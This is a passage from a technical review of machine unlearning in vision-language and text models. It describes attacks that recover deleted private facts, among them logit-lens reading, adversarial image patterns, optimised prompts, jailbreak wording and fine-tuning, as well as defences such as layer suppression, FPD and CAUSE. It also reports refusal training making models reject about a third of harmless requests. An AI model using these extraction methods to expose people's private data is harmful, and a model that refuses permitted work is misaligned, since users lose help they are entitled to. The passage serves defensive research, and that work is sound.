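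Another study of text-only models, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), compared a model's internal vectors before and after unlearning. The vectors hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in later ones, which also suggests that the model still encoded the information and had mainly changed how it produced its output.

The choice of layer may make a difference. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), editing layer 30 of a text-only model barely changed the share of deleted facts that the logit lens could find. Editing layers 9 and 16 lowered that share to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. Editing an early layer does not guarantee such a drop, though, since Patil and colleagues edited layer 7 and could still recover deleted information.

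### Why training on "I don't know" hid the least

Refusal training did worst by a wide margin, with recovery rates of 75.9% to 93.0%. It looked as good as plain deletion when judged by the model's output alone, because it lowered the probability of the true answer by 96.5% and plain deletion lowered it by 95.6%.

The difference probably arises because refusal training acts on the true answer only indirectly, through a fixed reply. In the simplest case, it adds an amount $c$ to the score of the reply's first token, which had probability $p_d$, and leaves all other scores alone. The probability of any other token then changes from $p_a$ to

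$$p_a' = \frac{p_a}{1 + (e^{c}-1)\,p_d}.$$

When the refusal becomes more likely, the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If "forest" had a probability of 80% and this shrinks by 96.5%, it ends up at 2.8%, but "forest" is still the second most likely token, behind the refusal. An attacker with 20 guesses would find it easily. Plain deletion lowers the probability of "forest" specifically, so other words can overtake it.

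Patil and colleagues suggest instead that some objectives lower the answer's probability so much that the drop gives the answer away. This fits the 93.0% for the attack that looks for sharp changes, but it does not explain why refusal training leaks so much more than plain deletion, even though both lower the probability by almost the same amount.

### Does training on unrelated data bring deleted facts back?

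Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the recovery rate after plain deletion from 30.0% to 41.2%. With about 500 items, the gap is 3.7 standard errors if the two rates are independent. The rate also rose for each of the other five objectives. Because the unrelated data did not contain the answers, the increase suggests that the edit had hidden some facts and that further training made them partly recoverable. But Patil and colleagues still read the answers from the model's layers, so the experiment does not show that the model would output them.

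In text-only models, the effect can be much larger. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that a deletion had suppressed. One possible reason, according to the survey, is that NPO tends to leave a model at a point where a small change in the weights sharply weakens the forgetting, so training on almost anything could undo it.

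In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities and then trained it on up to 1,000 unrelated images. Afterwards, the model named the celebrities even less often, not more, and its accuracy on the people it should have remembered also fell.

The results may conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Patil and colleagues allowed 20 candidate answers from inside the model, which can detect a fact that has only partly returned, while Lin, Jia and colleagues checked the model's output. The deletions also differed in size, from a rank-one change in one layer to a change in all the weights.

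Training on pictures of the forgotten celebrities undid much more of the forgetting. For SLUG, a method that edits only selected weights, 1% of the deleted data was enough to undo more than 80% of it. But this training supplied the names again, so the model may have relearned them rather than recovered them. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how quickly a model that never knew these people learns their names from the same pictures.

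### Altered images that bring out deleted facts

In *SUA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, then used gradient difference to delete information about some of them. To try to recover that information without changing the model further, they computed a single pattern that can be added to any picture and is so faint that the altered picture looks almost identical to the original. They fitted the pattern to 600 of the deleted examples and tested it on 600 others.

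The model correctly filled in 56.0% of the blanks about these people before the deletion and 3.7% afterwards. The pattern raised this to 20.7%, recovering about a third of what the deletion had removed. Random noise raised it only to 4.3%, so disturbing the picture was not enough. A general improvement in the model's answers does not explain the result either, because accuracy on the people it was meant to remember rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The pattern also worked after NPO, raising accuracy from 7.3% to 22.2%, and it still recovered 19.8% when software first removed noise from the pictures.

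An attacker needs the model's weights to compute this pattern. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that needs only queries and the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It reached 7.8%, which is not clearly higher than the 5.8% they got with requests written into images. They did not test a version that uses only the model's text answers.

In both versions, the attacker also needs some of the deleted examples with their answers, though the researchers report strong results with 10 or fewer. A stranger who wants one person's address would not normally have a sample of other people's deleted records.

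The experiment doesn't include a model that was never trained on information about the deleted people, so some of the gain could come from better guesses. For example, a pattern fitted to 600 true answers might favour common occupations. Chen, He and colleagues include this attack in their benchmark and also report its effect on matched control questions, which should help distinguish recovered information from guesses.

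Attackers who control a text-only model's internal input vectors can also extract deleted text, but images make such control easier. Typed text must consist of existing tokens, so a user of an ordinary service cannot enter arbitrary vectors. Pixel colours can vary in much smaller steps, and the vision encoder turns those variations into vectors. An attacker could therefore compute the pixel changes on a downloaded model and upload the altered picture to a hosted copy, though Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test this.

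### How much did POPS recover?

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *POPS*, assume an attacker who can query a model and fine-tune it but has none of the deleted data. The attacker uses data about other people to find wording that draws out private details, then fine-tunes the model on the answers it gives. In July 2026, they reported that this attack recovered 82% of the knowledge that gradient ascent had deleted from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

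The 82% is a share of a very small loss. On four-option questions about MLLMU-Bench's invented people, the model scored 43.5% before deletion, 40.2% after it and 42.9% after the attack:

$$R = \frac{42.9 - 40.2}{43.5 - 40.2} \approx 82\%.$$

The deletion had lowered the score by only 3.3 percentage points, so there was little to recover. On fill-in-the-blank questions, where the deletion had a larger effect, the attack recovered about a third of the loss. Both *SUA* and *POPS* report this measure for the same model and benchmark:

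| Attack | What the attacker needs | Before deletion | After deletion | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SUA* | Weights and some deleted examples | 56.0% | 3.7% | 20.7% |
| *SUA*, without weights | Token probabilities and some deleted examples | 56.0% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| *POPS* | Queries, fine-tuning and data about other people | 25.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

The models in *POPS* had learned much less to begin with. Some of the gain may also come from a general repair of the model, since accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank questions rose by 3.7 points for the forgotten people and by 2.9 for the retained ones. In another run, with a milder deletion method, the attacked model scored 46.9% on the multiple-choice questions. Recovered knowledge cannot explain the whole score, because the model had scored only 42.0% before deletion.

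Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that images are essential to the attack. The attack raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3.7 points with images, but lowered it by 6.1 points when they removed the images from both stages. This shows that the attack works better with images, but it is weak evidence that the deleted facts survived mainly in links between images and text, because fine-tuning on text alone may have made the model worse at the test. The text-only attack also slightly improved the model's longer written answers, which would be unexpected if it had recovered nothing.

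The optimised wording alone recovered 70% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy, while fine-tuning alone on other people's profiles recovered 12%, or 0.4 points. In principle, attackers can also use both methods on text-only models, because neither depends on images.

A second round of gradient ascent made the deletion more thorough, and the POPS attack no longer raised accuracy. But the model's score on the people it was meant to retain information about also dropped, from 43.6% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

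### Deleted facts in written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can read that reasoning can find information that the answer withholds. For example, the reasoning might identify the woman in a portrait as Mara Ellingsen, who lives in Tromsø, before the model replies that it can't say where she lives.

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added written reasoning to MLLMU-Bench to measure how often a model's reasoning reveals facts it was meant to forget. Its leakage score averages the share of reasoning texts that state such a fact word for word and the share that another model judges to imply it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 5% of the people to be forgotten, the score was 82.4% before deletion and between 66.2% and 76.8% after seven existing methods.

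These methods also had little effect on the final answers. Gradient difference lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 60.7% to 53.6% and the leakage score from 82.4% to 72.5%, so both remained at 88% of their original values. The main comparison therefore shows weak deletion overall, and it does not count the cases in which the answer was wrong but the reasoning revealed the fact.

A second experiment, using the researchers' own method, separates the two better. This method leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal vectors while it runs. When the shift was based only on final answers, accuracy fell by 14.7 points but leakage fell by only 6.4. When it was based on the reasoning as well, accuracy fell by 28.2 points and leakage by 34.2. Suppressing an answer can therefore leave most of the leakage in the reasoning, and even the best result left leakage at 48.2%.

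Later work has adopted a stricter standard. *LEMUR* (2026) requires that neither the reasoning nor the answer reveal any of a person's private details, including those the user did not ask about. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning similarly for text-only reasoning models, so the problem does not depend on images. But a photograph adds one risk, because reasoning that identifies the person gives the user a name to search for.

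### When is hiding enough?

If users can only send questions and read answers, a developer may not need to remove a fact from the weights. Outsiders cannot apply the logit lens, and the developer can keep the model's reasoning private and withhold token probabilities, which rules out the weaker version of SUA. On this view, a deletion works if no realistic query brings the fact back.

That standard is reasonable, but it requires testing more than the obvious queries. In experiments by Lin, Jia and colleagues, after one method retrained only the vision encoder, the model named the forgotten celebrities in 6% of their pictures. When the researchers supplied the name and asked whether the picture showed that person, the model answered yes 93% of the time. A general tendency to answer yes could inflate this figure, but an attacker might still use the model to confirm a guess. Another method that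 retrained the vision encoder lowered the rate to 4%.

Hints can also be enough to get the model to give a deleted name. After deletion with SLUG, the model named the celebrities in 4% of pictures, and in 33% when the question included a vague description of the person. The hint may have helped the model guess a famous name, since it also raised the score before deletion, from 77% to 90%. Both of these attacks need only ordinary queries.

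Hiding the information is more clearly inadequate once a company releases the model's weights. Anyone can then try to recover the information by reading the intermediate layers, optimizing altered images against the model, or retraining it, and the company cannot limit the number of attempts or withdraw the copies. The same applies if someone steals the weights or the company later publishes a model it had kept private.

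Fine-tuning services fall in between, because customers can upload training data and query the modified model but usually can't see its weights. The 82% reported for POPS does not directly apply to these services, because the search for effective wording needs gradients, which Li, Zhu and colleagues consider available mainly for open models. The text-only result with 10 unrelated examples is more worrying, since a customer could undo a deletion without meaning to. A provider could test each fine-tuned model for the return of deleted facts, but it would then have to keep a list of the information people had asked it to erase.

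## Which deletion methods hold up when both image and text are used?

Two deletion methods have done well against attacks that use images. One is layer suppression, which Patil and colleagues call the Head Projection defence. When attacks used a new picture and a new question, it lowered the share of answers recovered from 45.5% to 15.7%. The other is FPD (FFN-Perturbed Self-Distillation), which Gu and colleagues introduced in November 2026. Attacks on it succeeded 8% to 16% of the time, depending on the type. The tests used different models, facts and numbers of guesses, so they don't show which method is better.

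Most other methods designed for multimodal models have been tested only with ordinary questions that give a name or a photo. These tests can show whether a deletion works for both text and image inputs, but not how much a determined attacker could still recover.

### Editing the language model or the projector

Patil and colleagues applied layer suppression to the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and to a feed-forward matrix in its language model. The attacker had 20 guesses per answer.

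| Attack | Language model edited | Projector edited |
|---|---|---|
| New picture | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Jailbreak added to the question | 10.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 15.7% | 57.3% |
| Most likely tokens in each layer | 3.6% | 20.5% |

Editing the projector left far more answers recoverable than editing the language model's layers. Patil and colleagues suggest that the projector only translates the image, while the language model's layers form the associations that make up the knowledge, so editing the projector would leave those associations in place.

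However, editing the language model lowered the probability of the true answer by 99.9%, while editing the projector lowered it by only 95.4%, which leaves 46 times as much probability. If the answer's probability started at 80%, 20 random samples from the model with the edited projector would include it about 53% of the time, even with the original picture and question. Much of the 57.3% could therefore come from a weaker deletion. A fair comparison would suppress the original answer equally in both places.

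*MMUnlearner* tested another deletion method, which targets a model's ability to recognise people, on different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before deletion, the model correctly answered 45.8% of multiple-choice questions about pictures of the people to be forgotten. This fell to 30.4% when the researchers changed the language model and projector, and to 33.6% when they changed only the vision encoder. But changing only the vision encoder also lowered accuracy on pictures of real people from 47.4% to 38.3%, while changing the language model and projector barely affected it.

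These figures may be imprecise. Accuracy on typed questions about the forgotten people fell from 38.4% to 33.0% after only the vision encoder was changed, but typed questions bypass that encoder, so their scores should have stayed the same. Either the test supplied an image with those questions, or the scores vary by several points between runs.

### Pushing the answer down in every layer

Layer suppression uses the logit lens, which shows roughly what word a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The goal is to keep the deleted answer out of the $k$ most likely tokens, both in a chosen set of layers $L$ and in the final output. Patil and colleagues describe the objective as a max-margin loss, which generally has the form

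$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max\big(0,\; z_\ell(y) - z_\ell^{(k)} + m\big).$$

Here $z_\ell(y)$ is the score that the lens gives the answer $y$ at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score of any token at that layer, and $m$ is a safety margin. Suppose $k$ is 10, the margin is 1, the tenth-highest score is 4, and "forest" has a score of 6.5. The layer then adds $6.5 - 4 + 1 = 3.5$ to the sum. Training lowers the score of "forest" until it is below 3 and the layer adds nothing.

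Layer suppression addresses a weakness of refusal training, which can make all words other than the refusal less likely without changing their order. Layer suppression changes the answer's rank directly and also acts on the intermediate layers, where plain deletion often leaves the answer readable.

The fall from 45.5% to 15.7% is about 11 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Part of the improvement may come from more thorough deletion, because plain deletion lowered the answer's probability by only 95.6%. Patil and colleagues did not test whether plain deletion would do as well if they continued it until the reduction reached 99.9%.

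Layer suppression also gives clearer evidence that changing the inputs helps an attacker. After a 99.9% reduction, the answer's average probability is at most about 0.1% with the original picture and question, so twenty random samples would recover it in no more than 2% of cases, or 3% allowing for rounding. Almost all of the 15.7% must therefore come from the new picture and question. However, the new pictures may show some of the answers, so some of the extra recoveries may not come from the model's memory.

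Attackers with access to the model's weights also recovered less, but how much less depended on how they read the layers. Layer suppression trains the model to keep answers out of the layers' most likely tokens, and attackers who read those tokens recovered 3.6% of the answers, compared with 30.0% after plain deletion. Attackers who looked for tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers recovered 13.3%. After brief fine-tuning on unrelated data, reading the most likely tokens recovered 12.1% of the answers according to one of the paper's tables and 5.2% according to another.

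The cost to other knowledge was mixed:

| Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Plain deletion | Layer suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Random other questions | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Other questions about the same picture | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Same question about a similar picture with a different answer | 5.9 | 0.7 |

Layer suppression did less damage on similar pictures but more elsewhere. Patil and colleagues also found it more sensitive to its settings. They tested facts with one-token answers and removed them one at a time, so the damage might accumulate if a developer had to remove thousands of addresses.

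A simpler defence, adding altered questions to the training for plain deletion, protected against all three kinds of altered question. Adding altered images helped only when the attacker used the same kind of image, a serious limitation because a developer can't predict what photographs an attacker will have.

### What should the model say instead?

Gu and colleagues argue that many deletions fail because they train the model towards the wrong replacement for the private answer. They judge a replacement by how much private information it still contains and how far it is from what the model would normally say.

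Researchers measured the private information in the replacement answers by training a copy of the model on them, one that had never seen the private profiles, and testing how many of the private facts it learned. They measured the distance between the replacements and the model's usual answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Refusals contained little private information but were far from the usual answers. Softened versions of the original predictions were closer but still contained many of the private facts. In two existing methods, replacements with more private information led to weaker forgetting, and those further from the usual answers did more damage.

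FPD takes its replacements from a frozen copy of the model, in which it sets the strongest feed-forward activations in every layer to zero. It does this at the image tokens for a question with a photo, and at the name in the question and the answer's key terms, such as "Tromsø", for a typed question. It then restores the copy's original predictions at the answer's key terms, to limit the change to the rest of the sentence. At the image tokens, it removed 50% of activations for Qwen3.5-9B but 5% for Gemma4-E4B.

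The model then learns to imitate the disturbed copy on the forget set while continuing ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPD}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{tar}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The disturbed copy's predictions are $p_{\text{tar}}$, and $\alpha$ controls the weight of forgetting. Gu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the copy normally gives "Tromsø" a probability of 85% but the disturbance lowers it to 3%, the model learns to give it about 3% and to spread the rest over other words as the disturbed copy does.

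Gu and colleagues found that they had to disturb the answer's tokens as well as the question's. When they disturbed only the question's, Qwen3.5-9B still gave 38.0% of the private keywords in response to typed questions, compared with 7.7% under the full method. Leaving out the restoration step roughly quadrupled the distance from the original predictions and lowered recall of facts about other people from 66.2% to 61.4%.

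The benchmark has 1,000 invented people. The table below shows results for Gemma4-E4B when the task was to forget 5% of them. UNDIAL trains the model on its original predictions after lowering the scores of private words. The first four columns give the share of private keywords in the answers, and the last gives a score out of ten for describing pictures of the forgotten people.

| Model | Forgotten, by photo | Forgotten, by name | Retained, by photo | Retained, by name | Describing pictures |
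|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 6.8 |
| Refusal training | 4.0% | 1.3% | 43.9% | 51.2% | 3.1 |
| UNDIAL | 34.0% | 40.0% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 6.7 |
| FPD | 6.3% | 7.3% | 57.8% | 63.3% | 5.9 |

FPD suppressed the facts almost equally for photos and names, but the model also lost 30% of what it could recall about the retained people from photos and 22% from their names. UNDIAL did much less damage but left more than a third of the private keywords recoverable.

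FPD can also make a model say false things about people. In one example, the model described a quantum research analyst as a "Wildlife Conservationist". This is harmless when the person is invented, but with a real person, the developer would be replacing a privacy problem with an accuracy problem.

### Do questions written into images get past these methods?

Gu and colleagues ran three black-box attacks on Gemma4-E4B, using 350 questions with a photo and 300 without. They typed each question with four kinds of adversarial wording, wrote it into an image, or asked it five times in its original form. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the private keyword.

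The table compares typed adversarial prompts with questions written into images. Each surviving share is a method's success rate divided by the rate before deletion. SMFA is a form of refusal training that filters out harmful changes to the weights. ASU trains on predictions from a copy of the model whose attention is spread more evenly.

| Model | Typed | In an image | Surviving share, typed | Surviving share, in an image |
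|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 79.4% | 29.4% | | |
| SMFA | 57.5% | 17.2% | 72% | 59% |
| UNDIAL | 37.3% | 18.3% | 47% | 62% |
| ASU | 27.9% | 12.8% | 35% | 43% |
| Refusal training | 12.4% | 8.0% | 16% | 27% |
| FPD | 8.2% | 9.2% | 10% | 31% |

Judged by success rates alone, writing the question into an image looks like the weaker attack against every method except FPD. But it was also much weaker before deletion. For FPD, the surviving shares are

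$$\frac{8.2}{79.4} \approx 10\% \quad\text{(typed)}, \qquad \frac{9.2}{29.4} \approx 31\% \quad\text{(in an image)}.$$

By this measure, four of the five methods removed less for images than for typed prompts. SMFA is the exception, with 59% surviving for images and 72% for typed prompts. The difference for ASU is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

We can learn little about photographs from these results, because more than half of the questions in both columns came with one. The columns instead compare typed wording with wording inside an image. The tests also differ in that each typed question had four adversarial versions, while each question written into a picture had one plain version.

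The two baselines may also cover different facts. Before deletion, the model answered only 29.4% of the questions written into images, and these may have concerned the facts it knew best. If all the typed successes against FPD came from this group, the typed surviving share within it would be $8.2/29.4 \approx 28\%$, almost the same as the 31% for images. To find out whether FPD really leaves a gap, Gu and colleagues would have to compare the two attacks on facts the original model gave in both tests.

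Asking FPD the ordinary question five times recovered more than either trick, producing the private keyword at least once for 16.0% of the questions. After refusal training, repetition succeeded for 11.1%, slightly below the 12.4% for typed adversarial prompts. An attacker with the 20 guesses that Patil and colleagues allowed would probably recover more. Gu and colleagues did not test attackers who can read the weights or fine-tune the model, so FPD's resistance to them is unknown.

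### Methods that train only on pictures

*MMUnlearner*, published in July 2025, deliberately removes only part of the knowledge. The goal is for a model to stop recognising a person in pictures while keeping the facts that it gives when someone types their name. To do this, the method selects which weights to change. With $\mathcal{L}_T$ as the loss on pictured questions about the target and $\mathcal{L}_P$ as the loss on everything the model should keep, including typed questions about the target, it allows the forgetting step to change weight $\theta_i$ only if

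$$\frac{(\partial \mathcal{L}_T/\partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial \mathcal{L}_P/\partial \theta_i)^2} \geq 1.$$

A large squared gradient means that a small change in the weight strongly affects the loss. The condition therefore protects weights that matter more for the knowledge to be kept than for recognising the target.

On MLLMU-Bench's fictional people, this lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about the targets from 55.2% to 44.0% when the questions included images, but only from 55.0% to 54.4% when they were text-only. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model still retrieved a good deal of the information even when shown images. The main experiments include no extraction attacks.

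This design suits a developer who wants to stop a model from identifying strangers but doesn't mind what it says about them by name. It would not be enough for a request to delete Mara Ellingsen's address, because anyone who knows her name can still get the address by asking the model.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, also train on questions paired with images, but they focus on which words of the answer to unlearn. In "This person lives in Tromsø", only the last word is private. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word, which can destroy the model's ability to form a sentence. Their method, ViKeR, shows the original model five pictures of unrelated people with the same question and averages its predictions. The private detail is no longer likely in this average, while words such as "lives"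 and "in" remain likely whoever is in the picture.

ViKeR then adds a penalty to gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions close to these averages. As a result, it multiplies the push against the true token $y_i$ at position $i$ by

$$1 - \lambda\,\bar{p}_i(y_i),$$

where $\bar{p}_i(y_i)$ is that token's average probability with the unrelated pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a word with an average probability of 98% gets about half the usual push, while a private detail at 2% gets nearly all of it.

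Cai and colleagues used ViKeR to make a model forget 15% of the people in MLLMU-Bench. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those people fell to 32.0%, close to the 28.0% it scored before learning any of the profiles, and its written answers about other people stayed as accurate as before. On CLEAR, however, the model could name only 4.2% of the people it was supposed to remember. The researchers also tested ViKeR with different pictures of the forgotten people, but their main experiments did not include typed questions about them or attacks.

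### Methods that edit both routes

Neuron pruning removes parts of the network directly. Modality-aware neuron pruning (MANU) scores each neuron's importance to the unwanted knowledge, taking the type of input into account, and sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026) argues that this method overlooks how neurons in successive layers work together and can remove neurons that other knowledge also needs.

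Its alternative, MIP-Editor, finds whole paths of neurons, one for text and another for images. It builds each path layer by layer, adding the neuron in each layer that gives the path the most influence on the answer. It then sets the neurons on both paths to zero and retrains only those neurons. The retraining pushes the internal vectors for the forgotten content towards a random direction and keeps those for other content close to their original values.

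An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B tested whether both paths are necessary. The figures are accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten:

| Path edited | Pictured questions | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| Text only | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Image only | 32.0% | 49.6% |
| Both | 4.8% | 9.3% |

Editing either path alone had little effect, while editing both had a very large effect. But the resulting 4.8% accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was either avoiding the right option or failing to give a valid answer. The main experiments do not include extraction attacks, which might have shown whether the answers were still in the model.

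CAUSE, which Li and colleagues introduced in November 2026, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to the model's internal vectors. The correction starts at the last position of the question and continues as the model writes its answer:

$$\bar{h}_j = h_j + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,(h_j A)\,B.$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices of rank $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The same matrices serve typed and pictured questions because in both cases the model has to produce the first word of the answer at this point.

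During training, CAUSE gives more weight to whichever kind of input still reveals more of the fact. Without this weighting, the share of 149 deleted facts recoverable from either a name or a picture rose from 20.1% to 34.9%. CAUSE also sets a separate target for each fact by measuring how confident the original model is in the answer when the clues to the person's identity are weaker. Without these targets, the share was 26.2%.

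Li and colleagues compared several methods on UMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% of the people as the forget set:

| Model | Forgotten, by picture | Forgotten, by name | Retained, by picture | Retained, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 88.0% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| NPO, trained on both inputs | 40.0% | 32.0% | 45.1% | 40.1% |
| MANU | 70.0% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
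| MIP-Editor | 40.0% | 40.0% | 42.4% | 36.2% |
| CAUSE | 14.0% | 20.0% | 82.3% | 63.5% |

In this comparison, MIP-Editor erased knowledge of the people it was supposed to retain almost as thoroughly as knowledge of the targets, while MANU left most of the knowledge in place. Of the four methods, only CAUSE clearly separated the two groups. But its developers ran the comparison, and another team might have found better settings for the other methods.

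Li and colleagues also tested CAUSE against attacks, using a small set of 50 pairs of questions. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as an answer shares more wording with the true one. Adversarial wording gave 0.081 with pictures and 0.231 with typed names, while altered pictures gave 0.132 and variations on the name gave 0.165. Before deletion, the model scored about 0.8 on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues note that a wrong answer can share wording with the right one, so even 0.231 may not mean that the model revealed the fact. They report adversarial wording and altered pictures separately, so it's unclear how CAUSE would do against both at once.

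A bigger limitation is that the original weights still contain all the sensitive information. Anyone who downloaded the model could leave out the correction, as they could with a separate LoRA add-on. A LoRA can be merged into the weights, but this correction can't simply be merged because it applies only from the end of the question onwards.

### Damage next to the deleted content

Standard tests can miss serious damage to a model's ability to answer harmless requests. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026), You, Chen and colleagues looked for "knowledge holes", meaning a loss of ability on harmless requests that resemble the deleted material. They took the structure of harmful answers, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and reused it in new requests about harmless topics such as cooking and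 gardening.

They then deleted harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and had GPT-4o rate its responses to the new requests from 1 to 10. MM-Vet is a standard test of a model's general ability with images.

| Model | Harmful answers | MM-Vet | Quality of harmless answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 | 1.3% |
| Refusal training | 5.4% | 23.4 | 3.96 | 32.5% |
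| RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 1.47 | 2.9% |
| SPAR | 0.0% | 25.4 | 7.07 | 2.2% |

RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for unwanted content, left the model almost unable to answer harmless requests that resembled the deleted material, even though its results in the first two columns look ideal. Refusal training made the model reject about a third of these requests.

The choice of retain set may have made the damage worse. You and colleagues used science questions that had little in common with the harmful answers, so the retain set did not train the model to write ordinary instructions. In *SafeEraser*, adding harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. A similar addition might have helped here.

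SPAR, the remedy proposed by You et al., tries to separate the general structure of an answer from its harmful content. It identifies the strongest patterns in the internal vectors of a frozen reference model and removes them from the vectors before computing the forgetting loss, so that training doesn't penalise them. It also trains the model on the forget set with the key words masked and the image blank, so that the model can still write sentences with that structure.

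SPAR worked on LLaVA-1.5-7B but failed on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the share of harmful answers rose from 17.0% to 80.3%. You et al. think that SPAR treated this model's existing tendency to refuse as a general pattern, and that the model's smaller internal vectors made structure and content harder to separate. SPAR is also sensitive to its settings. On LLaVA, halving the weight of the forgetting loss from its default raised the share of harmful answers from zero to 73.2%.

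The study covers harmful requests, not personal facts, and it does not test FPD, CAUSE or MIP-Editor. Those methods could have similar weaknesses. For example, a model that has forgotten one person's address might get worse at answering questions about anyone's home town.

### Deleting, refusing or filtering

Training a model to refuse is a serious alternative to deletion if outsiders can only send it questions. In Gu and colleagues' tests, refusal training had the lowest average attack success rate, 8.8% compared with 10.1% for FPD, and it avoids the false statements that FPD can produce. Its main drawback is the damage to other abilities. The average score on two general image benchmarks fell from 46.5 to 35.1, compared with 39.8 after FPD. Refusal training is a poor choice for a model whose weights are public, because Patil and colleagues recovered most of the hidden answers from the intermediate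 layers.

A developer can also filter the model's internal vectors while it runs. Lin and colleagues do this to remove a single detail about a person, such as their school, while keeping the rest of their profile. Their method, CLRP, finds the layer that contributes most to the unwanted answer. It then finds directions along which that layer's vectors vary a lot for the unwanted detail but little for the details to be kept. Each time the model runs, CLRP removes nearly all of each vector's component along those directions.

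With Lin and colleagues' filters, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B filled in an average of 2.0% of the blanks about the unwanted details, compared with 14.5% under the strongest training-based method. They filled in 29.8% of the blanks about the same people's other details, compared with 25.3% under the training-based method. But the researchers fitted a separate filter for each category of detail and each question format, and switched it on for that format. A real service would have to choose a filter for each message, and unusual wording or a picture in place of a name could lead it to choose the wrong one.

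Another option is to check the finished answer before the user sees it. The check would work the same way whether the question used a name, a portrait or writing inside a picture, because "Tromsø" looks the same in the output each time. However, the service would have to keep a list of the protected secrets. It would also have to determine whom the conversation was about, or it would block harmless answers about Tromsø's weather. None of the papers that introduced these deletion methods compares them with an output check, so it is unclear whether deletion protects the users of a hosted model any better than an output check would.
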